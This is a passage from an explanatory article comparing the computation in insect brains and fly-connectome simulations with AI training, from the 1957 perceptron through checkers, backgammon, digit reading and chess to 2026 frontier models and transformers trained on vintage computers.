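A second smell that activates 100 Kenyon cells at random will share about five with the first, so its total falls only to 97.5. If every smell activated 1,000 cells, two smells would share about 500, and the second would lose a quarter of its effect even though it was never paired with the shock. Keeping most cells silent therefore limits how much one memory damages another. Mixing the channels also helps, because there are 18 million ways to choose six channels out of 51, so even two similar smells are likely to activate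 some different Kenyon cells.

### Where the likeness to Rosenblatt's perceptron ends

Rosenblatt's Mark I had much the same design, with largely random wiring into a middle layer of threshold units, followed by a single trained layer.

| | Mark I Perceptron | Fly mushroom body, one side |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 400 light sensors | about 150 neurons carrying 51 smell channels |
| Middle layer | 512 association units | about 2,000 Kenyon cells |
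| Inputs per middle unit | up to 30 | about 6 |
| Outputs | 8 | 34 |
| Training signal | The operator marks an answer as wrong | Dopamine after reward or punishment |

Each Kenyon cell takes only a few inputs, so by Minsky and Papert's theorem an idealised mushroom body could not learn parity across the 51 channels, though a fly presumably never needs to.

The fly's wiring is less random than it first seemed. An early study of 200 Kenyon cells found no two with the same combination of inputs. Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, examined 1,745 and found clear patterns in which inputs reach which cells. Channels for food smells reach every class of Kenyon cell and provide most of the input to one class, while channels for attractive pheromones connect mainly to another. The pattern disappeared when Cheng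 and colleagues reduced their data to 200 cells, so the earlier study may have sampled too few cells to detect it.

About 8 per cent of a fruit fly's Kenyon cells respond mainly to sight, and according to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, each of them samples at random from a specific set of visual neurons. In *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues (2020) altered the ratio of input neurons to Kenyon cells in developing flies and found that the Kenyon cells determine how many inputs they receive. Evolution has apparently fixed which inputs are available and how many each cell takes, but the selection among them seems partly random.

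The training also differs. The Mark I's weights changed only to correct mistakes, whereas dopamine mostly weakens the active connections, whether or not the fly was about to do the right thing. But Li and colleagues found many connections from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons, so what a fly has already learned can influence its next training signal. This feedback may work like the critic in the 1983 pole balancer. The Mark I had no such feedback because a person operated the switch.

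A fly stores several memories of the same event. The mushroom body has 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine supply, and they learn by different rules. In effect, the fly has 15 small learning machines that share one middle layer.

### A bee beside an image classifier

Shor used Zhang's experiment to compare bees with a neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. The network saw one example from each of five categories, then classified a new picture of 32 by 32 pixels correctly 72.8 per cent of the time. The bees were right 60 per cent of the time with four choices, which Shor estimated would correspond to about 55 per cent with five. Other networks reached about 90 per cent, but Shor chose the least accurate one on the list because its performance was closest to the bees'.

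The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP to classify a picture. For the bee, Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, which by one estimate hold a third of the brain's neurons, and assumed that a choice takes five seconds:

13 billion FLOP/s × ⅓ × 5 seconds = about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

The bee therefore uses about a thousand times as much computation per choice as the network. This ratio is very uncertain, partly because the five seconds are a guess, but more because of Carlsmith's ranges for the computation needed to imitate neurons. With the lowest values the bee uses about 17 times as much as the network, and with the highest about 90,000 times as much.

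Shor found that bees needed orders of magnitude fewer examples than the network, which had trained on a large collection of labelled pictures. The bees learned from four pictures, though they saw them many times. Shor suspects that they needed the repetition more to work out the task than to learn the pictures.

Learning the task took a lot of computation by the standards of the 1980s. If each of the 80 visits lasted 30 seconds, a bee's nervous system performed about 3 × 10¹³ operations in the maze, six times as many as TD-Gammon's training required. The bee presumably used most of them to fly and see rather than to match pictures.

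Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Shor had compared a specialist with a generalist. Shah gave three reasons why this favours the network:

- A bee also uses its eyesight to judge depth and detect movement, while the network only has to classify pictures.
- Bees can probably classify a wider range of images, such as stylised ones.
- A bee may recognise the right picture and fly elsewhere because it wants to do something else. It might classify with 90 per cent accuracy and still land correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

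Zhang's results partly support the last point. The bees scored only about 60 per cent even when the right picture was identical to the sample, so something other than categorisation was limiting their scores. Shor blames their poor view of the pictures. Under either explanation, the score understates how well bees can categorise.

Shor made the comparison to test a method of forecasting AI that uses the amount of computation in a human brain to estimate how much a society-changing AI system would need. Applied directly, the bee result suggests that such a system would need a thousandth of the brain's computation. Shah thought it reasonable to multiply this by about 50, which gives a twentieth, but called the number a wild guess.

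### How much evolution had already done

Evolution's head start explains more of an insect's sample efficiency when more of its behaviour is inborn. Moravec's description of small nervous systems as hardwired largely fits flies. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains that wiring accounts for more of what a fly's brain does than learning does. Kenyon cells make up only about 3 per cent of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain.

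The description fits bees less well. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that a bee has 180,000 Kenyon cells, nearly a fifth of its neurons, and insects with more complex behaviour tend to have larger mushroom bodies. Inborn knowledge of flowers also does not seem to explain Zhang's results because, as Shor notes, the bees matched flowers no better than they matched other pictures.

Evolution more likely supplied the general equipment: eyes that detect edges and colours, flight control, an appetite for sugar, and a mushroom body ready to link what a bee sees with what it tastes. The 2019 network had to learn its equivalent from labelled pictures. Shor therefore suggests comparing what a bee learns during its life with how a trained language model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. On that view, most of the bee's training happened through evolution, before the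 bee hatched.

The amount of computation in that search is hard to estimate. If a million bees had been alive at all times over the past 100 million years, their nervous systems would have performed about 4 × 10³¹ operations, some 10¹⁹ times as many as TD-Gammon's training. This greatly exaggerates the computation needed to find a bee's wiring, because natural selection uses very little information from each life, mainly the number of descendants, whereas backpropagation computes a correction for every weight from every example.

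The result of evolution's search also had to fit in the genes. A fruit fly's nervous system contains some 25 million pairs of connected neurons, and naming the target of each connection takes about 17 bits, for a total of over 400 million bits. The fly's genome has roughly 180 million letters, which can store 360 million bits and must also encode the rest of the fly. Genes must therefore specify rules for growing the wiring, such as how many inputs a Kenyon cell takes, rather than list every connection. A programmer who knew those rules might need far less computation than evolution used to find them.

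### Simulating a whole fly's brain

Researchers have been able to simulate the wiring of a complete fly brain since 2024, when Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model has 127,400 neurons, all with the same electrical properties, such as the voltage at which they fire. The strength of each connection depends only on how many synapses it has and whether they excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. The researchers had to choose only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

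Activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons also activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as in a real fly. When the connection strengths were shuffled, this happened in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. Of 164 predictions compared with experiments on living flies, 91 per cent were correct. Without one large set of tests in which the correct prediction was usually no response, 84 per cent were correct.

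One simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread. Specialised hardware is much faster. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted the model onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, whose many small processors exchange spikes as neurons do. The chips suit the sugar test because they do little computation for inactive neurons, and only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons were active.

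In September 2026, a group including Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) introduced it to the public. A month later, *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated all 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections on one low-cost chip. The simulation usually ran slightly faster than real time, taking 0.087 seconds to simulate a tenth of a second, but it ran slower than real time when the simulated eyes saw a bright white field.

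Ye's simulation updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. At about seven arithmetic steps per update, that takes 12 billion operations, four or five times the estimate from counting the same animal's synapses. A 1-MIPS computer would need more than three hours to simulate one second, not counting the time to deliver spikes.

Ye also showed the simulated fly handwritten digits. A separate program, trained on 50,000 examples, read the activity of 554 neurons and identified 86.9 per cent of new digits. The fly's connections stayed fixed, so again only one layer was trained. A single trained layer attached directly to the pixels does about as well, so the fly's wiring gave no clear advantage. Ye used the digits mainly to check that a more compact way of storing the neurons' states did not change the results.

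Some demonstrations make these simulations look more complete than they are. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed a simulated brain walking in a virtual body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded by attaching the 302-neuron wiring of a roundworm to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to connect the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the virtual fly walked realistically. Walking is therefore not evidence that a simulation has captured a fly's brain, because the trained network can produce it. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's fly was not a full copy.

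Mineault makes a similar criticism of the videos that followed the release of the male map, including one of a simulated fly playing the video game Beat Saber. The simulated fly's creator said it had been overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others. In other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring or changed the strengths of its connections by backpropagation.

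The wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, including the exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't represent hunger or any other internal state, and its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. None of these three simulations can learn a smell, because their connection strengths never change. Shiu and colleagues also treat dopamine neurons as ordinary cells that excite their neighbours, so a simulated shock leaves no memory.

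## The same tasks then and now, 1957 to 2026

Between 1957 and 2026, the computation used to train a leading AI system grew by a factor of about 10²¹. Some of the early tasks, such as checkers and reading digits, are still used as tests, so we can see what the added computation achieved.

### How training compute grew

The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI, the last one via a December 2026 note by Our World in Data. The final column shows how long a honeybee's nervous system, at 13 billion FLOP/s, would take to do the same amount of computation.

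| System | Year | What it learned | Training compute (FLOP) | Honeybee equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | 1957 | Simple shapes | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 0.05 milliseconds |
| Samuel's program | 1959 | Checkers | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 0.03 seconds |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Pronunciation | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 seconds |
| Postcode reader | 1989 | Handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2 minutes |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 23 minutes |
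| AlexNet | 2012 | Objects in photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Language and general tasks | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 51 million years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Language and general tasks | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 billion years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Language and general tasks | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 billion years |

Epoch AI grades each estimate by how far off it could be. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the true figure has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. For the postcode reader, a count based on the network's connections gives 65 billion operations, and Epoch AI's figure is 23 times as high. The Sun-4/260 that trained it ran at 10 MIPS and could have executed 2.6 trillion instructions in the three days of training, so Epoch AI's figure is probably based on how long the machine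 ran, not how much arithmetic the network needed. For TD-Gammon, the two methods give results that differ by less than a factor of four.

About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest known figure, but another model may have used more.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly the rate at which chips improved, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The first estimate is based on only 19 systems, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. The second has held up well, since Our World in Data's figure of 4.3-fold growth a year since 2010 gives the same doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest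 language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the slower rate had continued after 2010, a typical system in September 2026 would have taken about 10¹⁷ operations to train, fewer than AlexNet took in 2012.

### Checkers

Samuel's program stayed well below the best human players. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel cite an editor at the American Checkers Federation who thought the program could not have competed in Class B, two classes below expert.

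Chinook, the program that did overtake the champions, learned nothing from experience. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on it in 1989. They set the weights in its scoring formula by hand and gave it a library of grandmaster games and a database of endgame positions with the correct result for each. In 1992 Chinook narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley fell ill during the 1994 rematch and withdrew. Chinook became champion and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, defended the title in 1995 with one win and 31 draws. Its rating reached 2814, while its closest human rivals were in the high 2600s.

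Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues then proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They first worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position in this database. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Alpha-beta pruning without the database would have needed about 10²¹, even under assumptions the team called unreasonably optimistic. Faster computers also helped. The database for eight pieces took seven years to compute, starting in 1989, but only a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

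It was proved in 2007 that no amount of computation can improve on Chinook's result against a perfect opponent. Even before the proof, checkers programs had little left to gain. In 2004, two of the strongest drew 620 of their 624 games against each other.

Much smaller programs can match Samuel's checkers program. Chellapilla and Fogel started with 15 neural networks, each with 5,046 random weights. In each round, they made a copy of every network with small random changes, had the 30 networks play one another, and kept the 15 with the most points. After 840 rounds, which took six months on a 400 MHz Pentium II, the best network played 165 games against people on a website. Its rating of 2046 put it in the expert class and above 99.6 per cent of the site's rated players.

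Checkers players have questioned that rating. The Checker Maven's *Review of Blondie24*, which covers the commercial version, rejects the claim of expert play but says the program does not do badly. The programmer behind the blog brainwagon examined the network's best win, against a player rated 2173, and found that the opponent, despite the expert rating, made an early move that lost a piece almost at once. The network was still probably stronger than Samuel's program, but its training took about 7 × 10¹⁵ processor cycles, some five million times the number of instructions in Samuel's ten hours.

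Better search alone might have taken Samuel's machine as far as its learning did. Chellapilla and Fogel also tested a program that only counted pieces. Searching eight moves ahead, that program was about 400 points weaker than their network at the same depth, which would put it near 1650, inside Class B. That rating is a rough estimate based on 11 decided games and a website's ratings. Samuel's best pruning left 2.6 moves to consider per position, so a search eight moves deep would cover about 2,100 positions, and the IBM 704 could score 3,300 in a turn.

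### Backgammon

TD-Gammon was already close to the best human players in the early 1990s, so its successors had little room to improve against people. GNU Backgammon, a free program that also evaluates positions with a neural network, has a rating of about 2100 on one online server. At its best, it ranks in the top five of more than 6,000 players there.

The strongest backgammon programs are now hard to rank. The usual test compares a program's judgement with a rollout, in which a computer plays on from the same position many times with different dice rolls and averages the results. Backgammon Galaxy's *Engine Analysis* points out that rollouts are too uncertain to show which of the best programs is more accurate.

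Extra computation still reduces mistakes, but by less each time. When the backgammon program eXtreme Gammon searches four levels deep instead of three, its errors fall by about a quarter, and a fifth level removes another 14 per cent. Each extra level requires considering all 21 possible dice rolls again, so computation grows far faster than accuracy.

Playing backgammon as well as TD-Gammon, whose first version had about 8,100 weights, still doesn't require a much larger network, but training one now takes far less time. A laptop that performs 100 billion operations per second could do the 18 trillion operations that Epoch AI estimates the training took in three minutes.

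### Handwritten digits

The 1989 postcode reader misread about 5 per cent of new digits. Researchers later moved to MNIST, a collection of 70,000 digits that are generally easier to read, so later scores are not strictly comparable with that one. In 1998 LeNet-5, a larger network from the same group, misread about 95 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits after 2.8 × 10¹² operations of training. In 2011 the Swiss institute IDSIA reduced this to about 27 by combining the answers of several networks. This took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than 18,000 times as many as LeNet-5, to correct about 68 more digits. Some of the remaining misread digits are so badly written that people disagree about them.

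A year later, AlexNet took on a much harder task with only nine times as much computation as IDSIA's networks. It sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, using a larger version of LeNet-5's design. The correct category was among AlexNet's five best guesses for about 85 per cent of new photographs, compared with 74 per cent for its nearest competitor. The postcode reader's Sun-4/260 would have needed some 2,600 years to train AlexNet, so researchers in 1989 could not have attempted this task even if they had known AlexNet's design.

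Networks with fewer than 10,000 weights, about as many as the 1989 digit-reading network had, can now read MNIST digits with an error rate below 1 per cent.

### Road following

Later versions of ALVINN drove about 90 miles on public highways, at up to 70 miles per hour, but each network could handle only the kind of road it had been trained on. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities and had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Waymo does not publish how much computation it uses for training, so the amount of computation behind this improvement is unknown.

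ALVINN's only output was a steering direction, so however well it was trained, it could not have stopped for a pedestrian or worked as a taxi. Waymo's cars use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and their software predicts what other road users will do. Much of the extra computation and equipment therefore serves tasks that ALVINN's designer left to a person.

Small networks are still enough for ALVINN's task of staying on the road. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and their colleagues trained a lane-keeping system whose steering part had 19 neurons and 253 synapses, in an arrangement inspired by the roundworm's nervous system. A separate network that first reduced the camera image to 32 features brought the total to about 75,000 adjustable numbers. That was small for 2020, but 15 times as many as ALVINN had when it learned from a human driver.

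### What frontier models do in late 2026

The largest models of 2026 can take on tasks they weren't individually trained for, because people can describe a new task to them in words. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 98 per cent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. It scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 now leave about as little room for improvement as MNIST did in 2011.

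GPT-6 Astra also operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, taking about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model completed 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes per task.

No single model is best at everything. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new overall record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, studied security fixes that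 had not yet reached users and produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

The most capable models don't always use the most training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and often considerably less. That limit is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Fable may be an exception.

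### A seven-million-weight puzzle solver

Some researchers have recently studied instead how much a very small network can do. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. It solves puzzles from the earlier versions of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

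The network has only two layers, but it uses them repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. On each cycle it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then uses the notes to revise the draft. It improves the draft in up to 16 rounds. A small network can therefore carry out a long calculation, just as a short computer program can by looping.

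The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45 per cent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion weights, scored about 16 and 1 per cent. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the puzzles' answers, along with up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle altered by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. The small model also accepts only grids, while DeepSeek-R1 can do other tasks, such as writing a program or explaining a joke.

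Training took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $1,000 to rent at $2 to $3 an hour per chip. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10²¹ operations, so that is the most training could have used. It is about one four-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but still far more than the early machines used. It is up to 2,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, and a honeybee's nervous system would need about 2,400 years to perform as many operations.

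## Modern methods run on old machines, 2020 to 2026

The Tiny Recursive Model has few weights, but it was trained on chips far more powerful than any available in the 1980s. Since 2020 several programmers have tried the opposite, running modern methods on old computers. If a modern method can do a task on a machine from 1970, slow hardware cannot have made that task impossible in 1970. Damien Boureille, who wrote two of these programs, went further in an online discussion, saying that the bottleneck had only ever been ideas, not hardware.

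### Exclusive-or and digit reversal on a PDP-11

Boureille's first program, Xortran, uses backpropagation to train a network with a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or. He wrote it in Fortran IV, a programming language of the 1960s, for the IBM 1130 of 1965 and the PDP-11/20 of 1970. The computers of 1970 were fast enough for backpropagation on at least this problem, though Minsky had thought they were perhaps too slow for the method.

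In March 2026, Boureille, writing as dbrll, described a more ambitious program in *ATTN/11*. It trains a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer that ran at about 0.065 MIPS. The network has to reverse a sequence of eight digits, turning 47496365 into 56369474, for example. It has to learn the rule from random sequences paired with the correct answers, adjusting its 1,216 weights by backpropagation.

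What distinguishes a transformer from earlier networks is attention, a way for each position in a sequence to draw information from the others. ATTN-11 represents each position by a list of 16 numbers, which depends on both the digit and its place in the sequence. From this list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To score how relevant position B is to position A, the program multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It then converts A's scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

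share = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all positions

Position A receives a mixture of all the values in these proportions.

Suppose a shorter sequence is 7, 2, 5, and the first position gives the three positions scores of 0, 1 and 5. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.7 and 148.4, so the shares are under 1 per cent, about 2 per cent and about 98 per cent. The first position gets nearly all its information from the last digit, 5, which is the correct first digit of the reversed sequence. Training has to find weights that produce this pattern of scores for any digits.

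After 50 training steps the network got 22 per cent of digits right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It reached 66 per cent at step 250, 98 per cent at step 300 and 100 per cent at step 350, and then reversed ten out of ten test sequences. If each step used one sequence, as the program's memory layout suggests, the network had been trained on only 350 of the 100 million possible sequences, so it must have learned the rule rather than memorised the answers.

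### How 6.5 hours became 5.5 minutes

Boureille's first version would have taken most of a working day on the PDP-11 and possibly a week on the IBM 1130. He considered this unacceptable even by the standards of the 1970s, when many users shared one expensive machine. The times for the two Fortran versions are his estimates for the real hardware.

| Version | Training steps | Time on the PDP-11 |
|---|---|---|
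| Fortran, one step size for all weights | 1,500 | about 6.5 hours |
| Fortran, three step sizes set by hand | 600 | about 2.5 hours |
| Assembly language, fixed-point arithmetic | 350 | 5.5 minutes |

Training worked best with a step size of 0.08 for the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, 0.01 for those that represent the digits and positions, and 0.0025 for those that produce the final answer. A modern programmer would normally use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight automatically. But Adam stores two extra numbers per weight and requires a square root and a division for every update, both slow on a PDP-11. Setting the three step sizes by hand avoided the extra storage and arithmetic, and let the program fit in 32 kilobytes of memory instead of 64.

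The program also avoids floating-point arithmetic. When the network computes an answer, it stores each number as a whole number of 256ths. For example, 0.75 becomes 192 and 0.5 becomes 128. Multiplying them gives 24,576. Shifting that result eight binary places to the right divides it by 256, giving 96, which represents 0.375.

That precision is too coarse for learning, because many corrections to a weight are smaller than 1/256 and would round to zero. The program therefore calculates corrections in units of 1/32,768 and keeps a master copy of each weight in units of 1/65,536. Four corrections of 0.001 would each round to zero if applied separately to the coarser copy, but in the master copy they add up to 0.004, which is enough to change the coarser one. The two copies of the weights and the corrections take up 9.6 of the 19.2 kilobytes the program uses.

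Softmax needs exponentials, which are slow to calculate. Boureille worked out 256 of them in advance and stored them in a table, so the PDP-11 can look up each one with a single instruction. A second table supplies logarithms for the progress reports. Training does not need them, because the error signal for each possible digit is the probability the network gave it, minus 1 if that digit was correct.

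Between the first version and the last, the number of steps fell about fourfold, while the time per step fell 16-fold, from 15 seconds to just under one. Most of the improvement therefore came from efficient programming, which people in the 1970s already did well. Samuel had used shifts and tables to speed up his checkers program in the 1950s.

Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* reports that Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, reproduced the result on another machine, a PDP-11/44. The program again reached 100 per cent after about 350 steps, this time in 3.5 minutes. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* says that Boureille also trained a transformer on a 1960s IBM computer, but it appears to confuse ATTN-11 with Xortran.

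Even the IBM 704 was probably fast enough to train the network. Based on the network's design, 350 training steps require about ten million multiplications and as many additions. At 240 microseconds each, the multiplications would have taken a 704 forty minutes. The additions and the rest of the program might have brought the total to a few hours. The program would have been a tight fit in the basic machine's memory. Samuel's checkers program executed about seventy times as many instructions in its ten hours of learning.

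Reversing digits does not require a transformer. A simpler network could have 80 inputs, one for each possible digit in each of the eight positions, and 80 outputs arranged the same way. Each output would only have to copy one input. A single trained layer can represent this, so Rosenblatt's perceptron rule would eventually learn it. The network would have 6,400 weights, about five times as many as ATTN-11, but the method was available in 1960. ATTN-11 shows that a 1970s computer could train attention, but not that attention would have let it do anything new.

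### Programs that learned on a modern computer

Sean Lavigne, writing as SeanFDZ in *MacMind*, trained another 1,216-weight transformer on a Macintosh SE/30, a late-1980s personal computer. It learned to rearrange eight digits into the order required by the first step of the fast Fourier transform, a common method of analysing signals. Training took about 1,000 steps and ran overnight. The Macintosh was a faster computer than the PDP-11/34A, but training on it was slower because Lavigne wrote the program in HyperTalk, a language for making interactive card stacks, and stored each set of weights as a line of comma-separated text.

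A larger transformer runs on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, but was not trained on it. AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes a chat program with about 25,000 weights and two layers of attention. Its developer provides software that trains the network on a modern computer and then copies the weights to a floppy disk. The Commodore takes about a minute to produce each token, a short piece of text. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the network, so training on a million tokens could have taken the Commodore up to six years.

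adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026) produces text, but rarely a sensible reply. In the online discussion that followed, one user typed "hey" and received "HELLO! RE SOUNDS ME. MEFUL!" Another told it that he was on fire, and it answered "IGLAY!" One participant was fairly sure that a Markov chain, which picks each word or letter according to how often it followed the previous few in a sample of text, would predict text better. Another thought the transformer was the more powerful model, but that a Commodore 64 was too weak to show what it can do. A third preferred ELIZA, a 1960s chat program with hand-written rules. Nobody in the discussion measured how the programs compare, but the samples give little reason to think that a transformer would have improved conversation on a home computer in 1982.

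*Z80-μLM*, by quesomaster9000, describes another chat program that also learns on a modern computer. The program stores each weight in two bits, fits into 40 kilobytes and runs on a 4 MHz Z80, a processor from 1976.

| Program | Old computer | Task | Where it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xortran | IBM 1130 and PDP-11 | Exclusive-or | Old computer |
| ATTN-11 | PDP-11/34A | Reversing eight digits | Old computer |
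| MacMind | Macintosh SE/30 | Rearranging eight digits | Old computer |
| Soul Player C64 | Commodore 64 | Chat | Modern computer |
| Z80-μLM | Z80 with 64 kilobytes | Chat | Modern computer |

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

Unlike these programs, the postcode reader of 1989 did a job that people in the 1970s and 1980s needed done. Its builders reported enough detail for someone to rebuild it, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, did so for a 2022 article, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. His laptop trained the network about 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation had.

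The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy took the same number of digits from MNIST and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. His copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1 per cent, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one after another without making the network larger.

| Method | Passes through the training digits | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
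| Copy of the 1989 method | 23 | 82 |
| With an error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| With Adam, and a slight pull of the weights towards zero | 23 | 72 |
| With training pictures shifted by up to one point | 60 | 43 |
| With dropout and a simpler type of unit | 80 | 32 |

The new error measure eliminated mistakes on the training digits but slightly increased them on the test digits, a sign that the network was memorising its examples. The later changes mostly made memorising harder. Dropout, for instance, switched off a random quarter of the units in one layer at each training step, so the network could not rely too heavily on any one of them. Changing the type of unit made little difference by itself, which fits the view that sigmoids do most harm in networks with many more layers.

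Together the changes removed 61 per cent of the errors. Eighty passes would have taken the 1989 workstation about ten and a half days instead of three, but LeCun's group could probably have waited that long. Better methods would clearly have helped with this task on the hardware of the time.

Shifting the pictures, an old technique, removed 29 errors, more than any other change. SRI's engineers had used nine shifted views of each character in 1967, though Karpathy wondered whether the technique was more recent than the 1989 network.

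Karpathy also tried the 1989 method on 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291. The number of errors fell from 82 to 54, and adding the modern methods reduced it to 24. He describes adding data as an effective way to improve the 1989 system without slowing its reading of digits. But he trained for 100 passes, or five million presentations of a digit, about thirty times as many as in 1989. The 1989 workstation would have needed three months, and someone would have had to label another 43,000 digits.

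Karpathy eventually ran out of changes that helped. Many other modern techniques are useful only in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

Fast hardware also helped him find out which changes worked. The five runs in the table and two checks he mentions would have taken the 1989 workstation more than five weeks, even if he had made no mistakes and run each one only once.

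### A modern chess program at 1994 speed

In chess, one can measure how much computation better ideas save, because players have ratings and programs can play at any speed. Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Hardware overhang means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the available programs use them poorly.

Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine, simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower versions of itself and older programs, and converted each limit into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). At 68 MIPS, Stockfish reached a rating of 2850, equal to Kasparov's. Intel's 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world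 champion three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke estimated the overall advantage of modern chess programs at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. The saving looks even larger compared with Deep Blue alone, because Moravec's figure for that machine, 3 million MIPS, is 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. However, Deep Blue's special chips did much of the work more directly than an ordinary program would have.

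Hippke's test favored the 486 by giving Stockfish a gigabyte of memory. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, he acknowledged that this much memory was "almost unheard of" at the time. A typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes, according to a participant in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*. Hippke expected the extra memory to shorten the ten-year gap by less than a year. The thread, which reports speed tests on old processors, supports his general result with an estimated rating of 2900 to 2950 for a later version of Stockfish on a 75 MHz Pentium.

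The advantage of modern methods shrank on older machines, the 386 processors of the 1980s. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow machine cannot do much with any program. The result is therefore little evidence of how much better ideas could have improved chess programs on a 1-MIPS VAX, and even less for an IBM 704.

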